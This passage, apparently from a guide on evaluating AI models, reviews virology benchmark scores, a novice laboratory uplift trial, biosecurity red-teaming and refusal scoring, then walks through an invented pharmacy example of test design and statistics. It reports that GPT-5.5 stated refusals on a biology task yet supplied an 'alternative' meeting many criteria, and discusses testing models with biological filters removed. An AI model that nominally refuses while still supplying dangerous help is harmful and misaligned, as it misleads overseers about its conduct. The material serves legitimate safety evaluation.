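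That 94% depends partly on how many questions each expert answered. Suppose every expert has a true accuracy of 22.1% and the model has 43.8%. If each expert answers 10 questions, the model will beat about 86% of them, counting ties as half. With 20 questions the figure is about 93%, and with 100 it is nearly 100%. The experts who beat the model in this example are just lucky. Luck may also explain one of SecureBio's results on another test, World Class Bio, where the only expert GPT-5.5 didn't outscore had answered just two questions.

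The test also compares the model with one person working alone. Virologists who get stuck usually ask colleagues, as SecureBio's own post points out, and a group of specialists might get much closer to the consensus in the answer key. It is fair to conclude from the 2025 results that o3 was better than most individual specialists at answering written troubleshooting questions in their field. The results don't show whether it could replace a laboratory's combined experience, or whether a beginner would know what to ask it.

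### Scores since 2025

The 2025 results are now history. The table adds two later ones from SecureBio:

| Reported | Model | VCT score | Experts outscored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75% |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| 2025 | o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 52.0% | 100% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | about 61% | not stated |

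SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) places Claude Opus 5.5 alongside GPT-6.2 Astra at the top and now gives the expert average as 21.6%. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61% on VCT-v2, a revised version that is harder to pass using shortcuts such as clues in the wording. Its score was similar on the original test, which suggests that shortcuts don't explain much of that score.

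Once a model beats every expert, comparing it with experts can't show further progress. GPT-5.5 had already beaten them all, so its successor's nine-point gain couldn't raise the percentile. Scores also don't rise together in every part of biology. On SecureBio's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra did modestly better than earlier models on human pathogens but worse on molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge.

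SecureBio reports a score of 52.0% ± 0.3% for GPT-5.5, based on at least ten runs. That margin presumably covers only the variation between runs. It is too small to include the uncertainty from the choice of questions, which is about ±5.5 points for 322 questions. GPT-6.2 Astra leads GPT-6 Astra by roughly three points. Because both models answered the same questions, that lead is more certain than two separate intervals would suggest, but a new set of virology questions could still shrink or reverse it.

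Some published scores cover only part of the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses only text questions and warns that its results "should not be interpreted as performance on the complete multimodal benchmark". According to the report, the full test has 279 questions, 172 of which need images. That leaves 107 text questions, but the original version had 101, so Beam's developers probably used a different version.

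### What happens to refusals

Many models refuse some biology questions, and an evaluator must decide how to count the refusals. SecureBio usually excludes them and reports accuracy on the remaining questions. As with unreadable answers in the cybersecurity tests, this choice can greatly change a score.

On the human pathogen test, GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% and refused almost no questions. Claude Opus 4, an older model, refused more than 90% of the questions but scored higher on those it answered. If refusals counted as failures, its score would be below 10%. Its score on the questions it answered is better evidence of what it knows, although those questions may well be easier or less sensitive than the rest. The score that counts refusals as failures is closer to what an ordinary user would get from it.

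A response that states a refusal can still help the user. In another SecureBio test, where models use software tools on multi-step tasks, GPT-5.5 stated a refusal in every run of one task but still earned some credit because it then offered an "alternative" that met many of the original criteria. Excluding all runs with a stated refusal would leave out this help, and scoring them as zero would understate what the user received.

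GPT-6.2 Astra's 61% comes from a version without the separate filters that block biological content for the public. Testing without them is a sensible way to measure what the model can do, since someone might get past the filters, but the score doesn't apply to the product most people use.

### Novices in a real laboratory

A trial with people can test the inference more directly. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. After everyone had four hours of training in using language models, the researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

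The participants worked for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together modeled how researchers produce a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which methods and materials to use. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The models included o3, which had outscored 94% of the experts on the VCT. Hong and colleagues also switched off the filters that might have blocked answers. If a high VCT score meant that a model could guide a beginner through laboratory work, this trial should have had a good chance of showing it.

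Hong and colleagues registered completion of all three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus) in advance as their main outcome. Four people with models completed all three, compared with five people without models.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
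| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | 0.025 |

The P-value is the chance of a result at least this favourable to the models if they made no difference. Only the last row is below the usual 5% limit, and that result needs some caution. It leaves out 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, so the two groups are no longer exactly as randomly assigned. Hong and colleagues also analysed four tasks in two ways each, which raises the probability that at least one result would be significant by chance.

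Other secondary results also favor the group with models, however. That group grew cells successfully about six days earlier on average. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of that group completed 21 of them. In an analysis added after the trial, they pooled all five tasks and estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

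### Why "no significant difference" isn't "no effect"

For the main outcome, the ratio is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are thus compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or raising it from 6.6% to about 17%, an increase that would matter a great deal to anyone worried about misuse.

The interval is so wide because very few participants finished. Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would require about 320 people in each group by the standard formula, four times as many as the trial had.

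A single very hard step can hide a model's help with the others. Suppose a project has four steps, and a model raises the chance of getting through each from 60% to 80%. The chance of finishing then rises from 13% to 41%. If the project also has a fifth step that only one person in ten gets through, with or without a model, the model raises the chance of finishing from 1.3% to 4.1%. The model still triples it, but with 77 people in each group that means about one success without the model and three with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

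To show that models have no important effect, researchers would have to decide beforehand how large an effect matters, and then find an interval that lies entirely below that size. If they had chosen a 50% increase, the trial would not have shown this, because this interval extends well above 50%. The trial gives better evidence against very large effects, since both intervals exclude a tripling, though narrowly.

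We can't infer much about current models from any of this. The trial ended in August 2025, and participants had GPT-5 for only its last two weeks. The best VCT score has since risen to about 17 points above o3's. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst that leading models could enable. They also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and simplified some tasks, so success in the trial wouldn't have meant that a participant could complete a whole project alone.

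### Bad advice or clumsy hands

One explanation for the gap between the VCT and the trial is that laboratory work depends on skills that people can't learn from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which fits this explanation. But the models also gave a lot of wrong advice.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reexamined the participants' conversations and notebooks, looking closely at the DNA task. That task begins with a choice of materials and method, which needs no manual skill. By the original count, 56 people in the group with models requested the right materials, and only 12 of them finished the task. That suggests a 21% success rate at the bench and a serious problem with practical skill.

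The notebooks showed that many people had requested several materials, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 succeeded (41%), so the practical barrier was probably lower than it had seemed.

If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a correct plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, since those who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written prompts better. They expect that a new trial could find a larger benefit.

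The evidence that models help novices is stronger for work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, they also beat experts who had only the internet.

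The large benefit in that study is compatible with the inconclusive result in the laboratory. When only the answer counts, a model that solves a written problem leaves the person little to do, but in a laboratory someone must still carry out the solution. The two studies also differ in their participants, tasks and models, so the difference between their results doesn't measure the size of the practical barrier.

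### How developers combine the evidence

A subject test measures only part of a model's dangerous capability, so developers use it alongside other evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, gives conclusions for two levels of chemical and biological risk. The lower level, CB-1, concerns help with making existing weapons, and the higher level, CB-2, concerns new ones. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and releases it with extra biological safeguards.

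To assess Opus 5.5 against the higher level, CB-2, Anthropic compared it with Claude Mythos 5.1, an earlier model it had judged to be below that level. The two models differed only modestly across a range of evaluations, and Opus 5.5 did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had decided the earlier judgment. Anthropic says these weaknesses limit Opus 5.5's ability to replace scarce human experts.

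So the conclusion about Opus 5.5 depends on how good the evidence about Mythos 5.1 was. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* finds that most of that evidence came from red-teaming, in which people try to get dangerous help from a model and judge what it gives them. The models fell short on strategic judgment, original ideas and judging how far their own advice could be trusted. A test with an answer key would hardly detect such failings, because its questions already define the problem. But red-teaming is hard to repeat, and testers who don't get the best out of a model may underestimate what it can do.

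OpenAI also goes beyond questions with known answers. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes an internal test in which the model predicts whether experiments will support particular hypotheses. The 21 results come from seven academics who haven't published them, so the model can't have read the answers, but the test is very small. If the model predicted 15 of the 21 correctly, the 95% interval would be about ±19 points, or wider if results from the same academic are related. Another evaluation simulates laboratory work, which tests whether the model can plan and follow through but doesn't test manual skills such as pipetting.

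Agreement between such different methods is stronger evidence than another high score on similar questions, because the methods are less likely to share a flaw. If a model did well on the VCT, made sound plans in long conversations with virologists and helped beginners succeed in a laboratory, the wording of the questions would be unlikely to explain its success. More question sets in the style of the VCT would still not show whether a model that answers correctly can help people do the laboratory work.

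### Errors in both directions

A score on a narrow test can easily overstate a model's danger. The virologists who wrote the VCT's questions knew which details mattered and included them in the prompt. A beginner may leave out an important detail, send no picture or fail to notice a wrong answer. More than two thirds of the VCT's questions include an image, but in the laboratory trial, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded one.

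Tests can understate the danger just as easily. An evaluator who uses a weak prompt, provides no software tools or counts refusals as ignorance may conclude that a model can't do something that a more persistent user could get it to do. In Zhang's study, models working alone often did better than novices working with them, so the novices weren't getting everything the models could offer. People may get better at using models, and developers can build tools that supply the right questions for them. A trial with today's users can therefore underestimate what people will later be able to do with the same model.

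These errors call for different checks. To find out the most that a model could contribute, evaluators should test it without filters, with good prompts and with the tools a determined user would have. To find out how much it helps beginners, they should use the prompts that beginners write. The conversations from the 2025 trial contain many such prompts, and running them through a new model would show, without laboratory work, whether its advice has improved. Finding out whether people could act on that advice would take another trial.

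## How to design and report a test limited to one topic

Drawing a conclusion about danger from a virology score requires a long argument. Test designers can shorten this kind of argument by first choosing the decision the test should inform, then writing questions based on that decision.

Suppose a hospital pharmacy is considering a language model for questions about drug interactions, in which one medicine changes the effect or safety of another. Doctors would send questions, the model would draft answers, and a pharmacist would check them. The pharmacy and all its results are invented.

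### Start from the decision

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, advises evaluators to decide why they are testing before they choose or run any tests. The pharmacy is testing to decide whether its pharmacists may start from the model's drafts. A missed interaction could harm a patient, while a false alarm wastes a few minutes, so recall matters more than precision. Before testing, the pharmacy therefore requires the model to find at least 90% of the real interactions.

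Next, the pharmacy writes the sentence it hopes to publish and leaves the result blank: "On questions from this hospital's doctors about interactions between prescribed medicines, this model, with this prompt and no search tool, answers __% correctly." Keeping this sentence on file prevents anyone from later widening the claim to all of pharmacology or switching to whichever subject scored best. *PREP-Eval*, a protocol for planning evaluations, similarly has evaluators choose and justify their analysis while designing the test (*PREP-Eval v1.0*).

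### Write down what belongs to the topic

People will disagree about whether "drug interactions" includes alcohol, grapefruit juice or herbal remedies. The pharmacy needs a written inclusion rule, such as "The question names at least two prescribed medicines and asks whether or how one changes the effect or safety of another. Questions about food, alcohol, herbal products or the dose of a single medicine don't count." Two pharmacists then apply the rule separately to 100 old questions. If they often disagree, the rule needs rewriting.

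Broader labels are even less informative. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking for Domain-Specific LLMs*, compared four medical benchmarks using a program that places texts with similar meanings close together. The questions formed clearly separate groups, so a "medical" score can refer to quite different material.

### Draw the questions from the intended use

The pharmacy logs the questions that doctors send in. It draws 4,000 at random from the past year, with at most one per patient, and 400 of them meet the inclusion rule. These 400 are the topic-constrained test. Their mix of common and unusual medicines matches what the model would face, apart from sampling error.

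Many test-builders start from documents instead, as Chen and colleagues did for PolyBench, which has 24,883 questions about one university. Their program compared the questions with the source documents, wrote more questions where coverage was thin, and left out redundant material. This is a sensible way to cover a set of documents, but it doesn't reproduce what people ask. More than half of the questions are about staff, and only about 11% come from public forums or lists of frequently asked questions. A student who mostly asks about deadlines might learn little from the total score.

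The pharmacy should also keep questions that look too easy. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, NIST found only a weak relationship between the difficulty that question writers assigned and the difficulty for 22 language models. Removing questions because they look easy would change the population of questions that the score represents without reliably making the test harder for the model.

For the answer key, two pharmacists answer each question independently and a third settles disagreements. If most models disagree with the key on a question, that is a good reason to recheck the answer, but not enough reason to change it. Berriche and colleagues flagged 1,140 cybersecurity questions on which most models disagreed with the key. An automated check of 998 of them, using web search, confirmed an error in the key for 24% and found the key correct for 65%.

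### Include cases the model should reject

Of the 400 questions, 160 concern pairs of medicines that interact and 240 concern pairs that don't, for a prevalence of 40%. Useful negatives include pairs that closely resemble interacting ones. For example, the antibiotic clarithromycin can make the cholesterol drug simvastatin dangerous, while doctors generally consider the related antibiotic azithromycin much safer with it. If the negatives were all pairs that nobody would suspect, the false-positive rate would be misleadingly low.

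A test can also include too few ordinary negatives. Harris and colleagues drew their restaurant reviews at random from those containing a word linked to stomach illness, so their false-positive rate applies only to reviews that pass such a filter. A health agency that used the same filter could rely on that rate, but one that gave the model every review would need a test that also included ordinary negatives.

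Their next task, extracting symptoms, used only reviews that people had already labelled as describing illness. It therefore can't show how often a model would invent symptoms for a healthy diner. (Sentences with bulk modulus data hid the same kind of error in ChatExtract.)

Nine tenths of the questions in the pharmacy's log are not about interactions, so the pharmacy plans a sorting step to send only interaction questions to the model. Suppose this step lets through 98% of the interaction questions and 3% of the others. Out of 4,000 questions, the model would then receive 392 interaction questions and 108 off-topic ones, so more than a fifth of what it receives would be off-topic. The pharmacy has to test the sorting step separately, because the score on the 400 interaction questions doesn't cover the off-topic ones.

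### Tune the prompt on other questions

Someone who tries twenty prompts on the test and reports the best one will probably overstate how well that prompt works on new questions. NAAIMES calls tuning on the items used for the reported score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in drawing out a model's abilities. It suggests dividing the items into three sets: two to five items for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score.

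Those shares would be a poor choice for many narrow topics. If the pharmacy split 500 questions this way, it would have 100 to 150 for the final test, with a 95% interval of about ±6 or ±7 points at 84% accuracy. NAAIMES describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of a set typically matters more. The pharmacy instead tunes its prompt on 100 questions from an earlier year and keeps all 400 for the final run. Questions about the same patient or from the same document should stay in the same set, for the same reason that topic leakage is a problem in authorship tests.

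When comparing several models, the pharmacy must also decide whether to give them all the same prompt. NAAIMES recommends identical scoring in every comparison, but allows different prompts when the aim is to find out what each model can do. In that case, each model should get a similar amount of tuning.

### Fix the scoring before the final run

Berriche and colleagues list nine settings that an evaluator should specify:

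- the prompt template and the chat formatting;
- the method of choosing tokens, the output limit and the sequences that stop the output;
- the rules for extracting answers, scoring them, choosing the denominator and averaging.

The pharmacy counts unreadable answers and refusals as wrong, because a pharmacist would have to start again. It also saves every response in full, so anyone can later change the extraction rule, the scoring, the denominator or the averaging and recalculate the score without running the model again. Changing the prompt or the way the model generates text requires new responses.

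If another language model grades the answers, NAAIMES advises checking its grades against people's on a representative sample. The pharmacists could grade 100 answers themselves and count how often the grading model agrees with them, separately for the answers they marked right and those they marked wrong.

The pharmacy should test the model at the temperature it will use. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, and setting it to zero makes the answers more consistent. Miller advises against doing this unless the purpose is to study the model at that temperature. In his invented true-or-false test, a model is right two thirds of the time on average. At temperature zero, it always gives its more likely answer to each question, and its score rises to 75%, though its knowledge is the same.

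### Decide how many questions

For an interval of ±h around an expected score a, the number of independent items is roughly

n = a(1 − a) × (1.96 / h)²

The pharmacy cares most about recall, so n is the number of questions about real interactions. To measure a recall of 90% to within 5 points, it needs about 138 of them. At a prevalence of 40%, that takes about 350 questions in total, so its 400 questions are enough. If only 5% of the questions concerned real interactions, it would need almost 2,800. It could then add more questions about real interactions, as long as it recorded how many it added and recalculated precision for the real prevalence.

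### Separate the topic from the prompt

The pharmacy now has an embarrassment of choices for its headline score. It ran the model on all 4,000 logged questions and looked separately at the 400 about interactions, each time with a plain prompt and with the prompt it had written for interactions:

| | Plain prompt | Interaction prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,000 questions | 70% | 72% |
| The 400 interaction questions | 84% | 90% |

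With the plain prompt, limiting the test to interactions raises the score by 14 points, from 70% to 84%. Within that topic, the new prompt adds another 6 points, bringing the score to 90%. A developer who ran only the first and last of these four combinations would see a rise from 70% to 90% and might wrongly credit all 20 points to the new prompt.

The order of the steps affects this split. If the pharmacy changed the prompt first, it would credit 2 points to the prompt and 18 to the topic. The two splits differ because the prompt helps more on interaction questions than it does overall. Statisticians call this an interaction (which has nothing to do with drugs). Its size is

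(90 − 84) − (72 − 70) = 4 points

Without the extra effect of combining the topic and the prompt, the fourth score would have been 70 + 14 + 2 = 86%. The 20 points can therefore also be split into 14 for the topic, 2 for the prompt's overall effect and 4 for the combination. The pharmacy's decision concerns only interaction questions, so the relevant estimate of the prompt's contribution is 6 points (2 + 4).

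The prompt's 6 points needn't all come from its advice about interactions. The 4,000 questions include the 400, so the scores on the other 3,600 must be 68.4% and 70.0%. A prompt about drug interactions thus added 1.6 points on questions about other things, perhaps because it also explained the answer format more clearly. If that part helped equally everywhere, about 4.4 of the 6 points would come from the advice. (A different experiment would give each question a prompt about its own subject. That would show whether such prompts help more with interactions than with other subjects.)

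The 14-point rise on the topic could reflect a real strength or just easier questions, and other models' scores can help show which. If three other models average 66% on the whole log and 79% on interactions, a rise of 13 points is normal for these questions, and the pharmacy's model has no special strength in the topic.

Testers should treat supplied documents the same way as prompts, and the effect of documents can be much larger. On PolyBench's yes-or-no questions, Chen and colleagues measured LLaMA3-8B's accuracy at 52.5% with a plain prompt, 53.4% with worked examples and 89.3% with retrieved documents. Guessing would give about 50% if yes and no were equally common. If a topic test supplies documents and the general test it is compared with does not, the difference in scores mixes the effect of the documents with the effect of the topic.

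### Compare answers question by question

Both prompts faced the same 400 interaction questions, so the pharmacy can compare them one question at a time:

| | Interaction prompt right | Interaction prompt wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt right | 326 | 10 |
| Plain prompt wrong | 34 | 30 |

The 356 questions on which both prompts succeeded or both failed don't affect the difference between the scores. That difference comes entirely from the other 44, of which the new prompt won 34 and lost 10. With g for the questions gained, l for those lost and n for the total,

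difference = (g − l) / n

standard error = √(g + l − (g − l)² / n) / n

This gives a difference of 6 points with a 95% interval of about ±3.2. If the pharmacy treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions, the interval would be ±4.6, and it would need about 840 questions per prompt to reach ±3.2. Miller notes that this improvement needs no extra data. It arises whenever two models or prompts tend to do worse on the same questions. He recommends publishing the difference, its standard error and the correlation between the two sets of scores.

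Comparing two separate intervals by eye is less reliable, because they can overlap even when there is good evidence of a difference. The pharmacy's two scores have intervals of about 80–87% and 87–93%, which overlap very slightly, while the paired interval for the difference runs from about 3 to 9 points. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's AI safety institute, describes two models that get 83 and 87 out of 100. Because their intervals overlap, it concludes that there may be no statistical reason to think the second model is better. That is right for this example, because even if the models differed on only four questions and the second got all four right, the result could be chance. One of two equally good models would get all four right one time in eight.

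Paired analysis can't make the estimate of the topic's effect more precise, because interaction questions and other questions are different items. The prompt's extra benefit within the topic is also less certain than the 6 points. If results differ between the two prompts on 12% of the 3,600 other questions, the extra 4.4 points have an interval of about ±3.4. The prompt probably helps more within the topic, but the extra benefit could be anywhere from about 1 to 8 points.

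The number of questions needed for a paired comparison depends on how often the two versions disagree. Let u be the share of questions on which exactly one is right, and D the true difference. For an 80% chance of detecting D at the usual 5% level,

n ≈ 7.85 × (u − D²) / D²

With disagreement on 11% of the questions, as here, detecting a 6-point difference takes about 230 questions. Detecting a 2-point difference takes about 2,150, and few single-topic tests have that many.

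### Many questions from one document

The formulas so far assume independent questions. Suppose the pharmacy had instead written ten questions from each of 40 medicine leaflets. A model that misunderstood one leaflet might then get most of the ten questions about it wrong.

With m questions per document and a correlation ρ between the results of questions from the same document, the equivalent number of independent questions is

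n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.2, the 400 questions are equivalent to about 143 independent ones, and the interval at 84% accuracy widens from ±3.6 to ±6.0 points. Two questions from each of 100 leaflets would be equivalent to about 167 independent ones, so half as many questions would give a slightly more precise estimate. When writing questions is expensive, it is usually better to find more documents before writing more questions about the same ones.

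This formula is useful for planning. Once the results are in, Miller calculates a clustered standard error from the actual scores. He adds a term to the usual variance for every pair of questions in the same group. The term is positive when both scores are above the average or both are below it. Accounting for the groups raised the standard error only from 0.46 to 0.51 points on RACE-H, a reading test, but almost doubled it, from 0.86 to 1.62, on MGSM, where each mathematics problem appears in several languages. Miller suggests printing the number of groups beside the number of questions, so that readers can spot the problem.

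Paired comparisons need the same adjustment. If a new prompt helps the model understand one leaflet, the model may correctly answer several more questions about that leaflet, and the simple formula would treat those gains as independent evidence.

### These questions, or others like them

NIST's report AI 800-3, from February 2026, calls accuracy on the exact questions in a test "benchmark accuracy" and expected accuracy on similar questions "generalized accuracy". Their estimates are usually about the same, such as 84% for both, but their intervals differ.

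For benchmark accuracy, the questions are fixed, and the only uncertainty is that the model might answer them differently next time. Generalised accuracy adds the luck of which questions ended up in the test. Write V for the variance between questions in the model's chance of success, W for the average variance between repeated answers to one question, and K for the number of answers per question. The squared standard errors are

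benchmark accuracy: W / (Kn)

generalised accuracy: (V + W / K) / n

For the pharmacy's plain prompt, suppose that V is 0.094 and W is 0.040. The 95% intervals are then:

| | One answer per question | Ten answers per question |
|---|---|---|
| These 400 questions | ±2.0 points | ±0.6 points |
| New questions like them | ±3.6 points | ±3.1 points |

Running the same questions ten times costs ten times as much and barely improves the pharmacy's estimate of accuracy on next year's questions. A published result of "84% ± 0.6" would give a correct interval for the old questions, but nobody will ask those again. Two models can also differ clearly on a fixed benchmark even though the evidence that they would differ on new questions is weak, as NIST found for some pairs on GPQA.

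Asking each question more than once helps more when the model answers inconsistently. In Miller's example, where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. NIST reports a real example from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. Models averaged about 83% both on questions about small tables and on judging whether arguments were valid. Their answers to each table question were more consistent, but their accuracy varied more from one table question to another. Repeating questions would therefore help more on the argument task, and adding new questions would help more on the table task.

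NIST also demonstrates a statistical model that estimates question difficulty and language models' ability together, as Xie and colleagues did for MMLU. This method gives narrower intervals for generalised accuracy but relies on more assumptions. For a single topic with a few hundred questions, the simpler formulas are easier to check.

### What published guidance covers

Several publications now give guidance on scope for different readers. STREAM (McCaslin and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests in the documents that accompany new models. TRIPOD-LLM (Gallifant and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist for medical studies that use language models. Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks to examine whether they measure what their developers claim, and made recommendations for people who build benchmarks.

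NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, a draft open for comment until the end of March 2026. The draft, which NAAIMES built on, covers how to choose and run benchmarks and how to analyse and report the results.

| Guidance | What it asks for on scope | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | The capability tested and its relevance to a particular threat | Whether the questions were a good choice |
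| TRIPOD-LLM | The intended use, the users and the patients concerned | Whether the sample is adequate for that use |
| Bean and colleagues | A definition of the ability, its limits, and items that represent it | How to document one particular run of a model |
| NAAIMES | A definition with exclusions, and a reason for choosing each benchmark | How to build a test or interpret its results |
| ISED | The purpose and the contexts to which the results apply | How to draw the topic's boundary or choose the sample size |

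STREAM and TRIPOD-LLM are reporting standards, so a developer could satisfy either one by describing a weak test in full. The description would still help readers see the weakness. Bean and colleagues address test design more directly. They found that only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

None of this guidance requires evaluators to test each scope with each prompt, as in the pharmacy's two-by-two table. Neither NAAIMES nor ISED calls for reporting the prevalence of positives, although NAAIMES notes that a company hiring staff might care more about precision or more about recall. An evaluator testing how well a model finds things could follow either document and still leave readers unable to work out what precision to expect in use.

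### The least a report should contain

Many people won't fill in a long checklist. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing, such as the prompt template or the output limit. The researchers note that checklists are a heavy burden and that earlier documentation schemes of this kind never became common. Their own system collects information from existing records and accepts incomplete entries.

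A full report can be expensive, but much of the necessary information already exists when the test ends. The settings are in the code, and the counts are in the results file. Labelling 400 questions takes far more work than stating how many there were. Evaluators can also save money earlier. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice from France's AI evaluation institute that evaluators should work out which results would change the decision, begin with light testing, and go further only if the first results justify it.

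ISED proposes a minimum of five things: the purpose, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the results (including statistical uncertainty), and any conflicts of interest. For a topic-constrained test, the inclusion rule and the number of positives belong in the minimum too. Without the rule, readers can't tell which questions the score covers, and without the number of positives they can't convert precision to their own conditions. The pharmacy's full report looks like this, with the minimum set marked:

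| | What the pharmacy reports | Minimum set |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To decide whether pharmacists may start from the model's drafts; required recall 90% | Yes |
| Topic | The written inclusion rule | Yes |
| Items | 400 questions drawn at random from one hospital's log, at most one per patient; 160 real interactions | Yes |
| Answer key | Two pharmacists, with a third for disagreements | No |
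| Model and prompt | Exact version, settings and full prompt; no search tool or documents | Yes |
| Tuning | 100 questions from an earlier year; all prompts tried | No |
| Scoring | Right or wrong; refusals and unreadable answers count as wrong | Yes |
| Accuracy | 360 of 400, or 90% (95% interval 87–93%) | Yes |
| Recall | 136 of 160, or 85% (79–90%) | Yes |
| False-positive rate | 16 of 240, or 7% (4–11%) | Yes |
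| Comparison | Plain prompt 84%; paired difference 6 points (3–9) | No |
| Not covered | Other hospitals; food, alcohol and herbal products; off-topic questions that pass the sorting step | Yes |
| Evaluator | The pharmacy, with no ties to the developer | Yes |

If the questions were sensitive, the pharmacy could withhold them and instead describe how it collected and checked them. ISED recommends this for dangerous material, and also keeping part of any test private so that future models can't be trained on it.

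People can easily drop the test conditions when they repeat a score. Reuel and colleagues give the example "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH", which actually refers to accuracy on only the advanced mathematics split of a 500-question version of that test. NIST lists unjustified generalisation beyond the test setting among the problems that need research.

An advertisement could overgeneralize the pharmacy's result in the same way: "The model is 90% accurate in pharmacology." A claim limited to what was tested would be: "With a prompt written for drug interactions, the model correctly answered 360 of 400 questions about prescribed medicines from one hospital's log (90%; 95% interval 87–93%). It missed 24 of the 160 real interactions." The missed interactions are decisive for the pharmacy because they put recall at 85%, below the 90% it had required.
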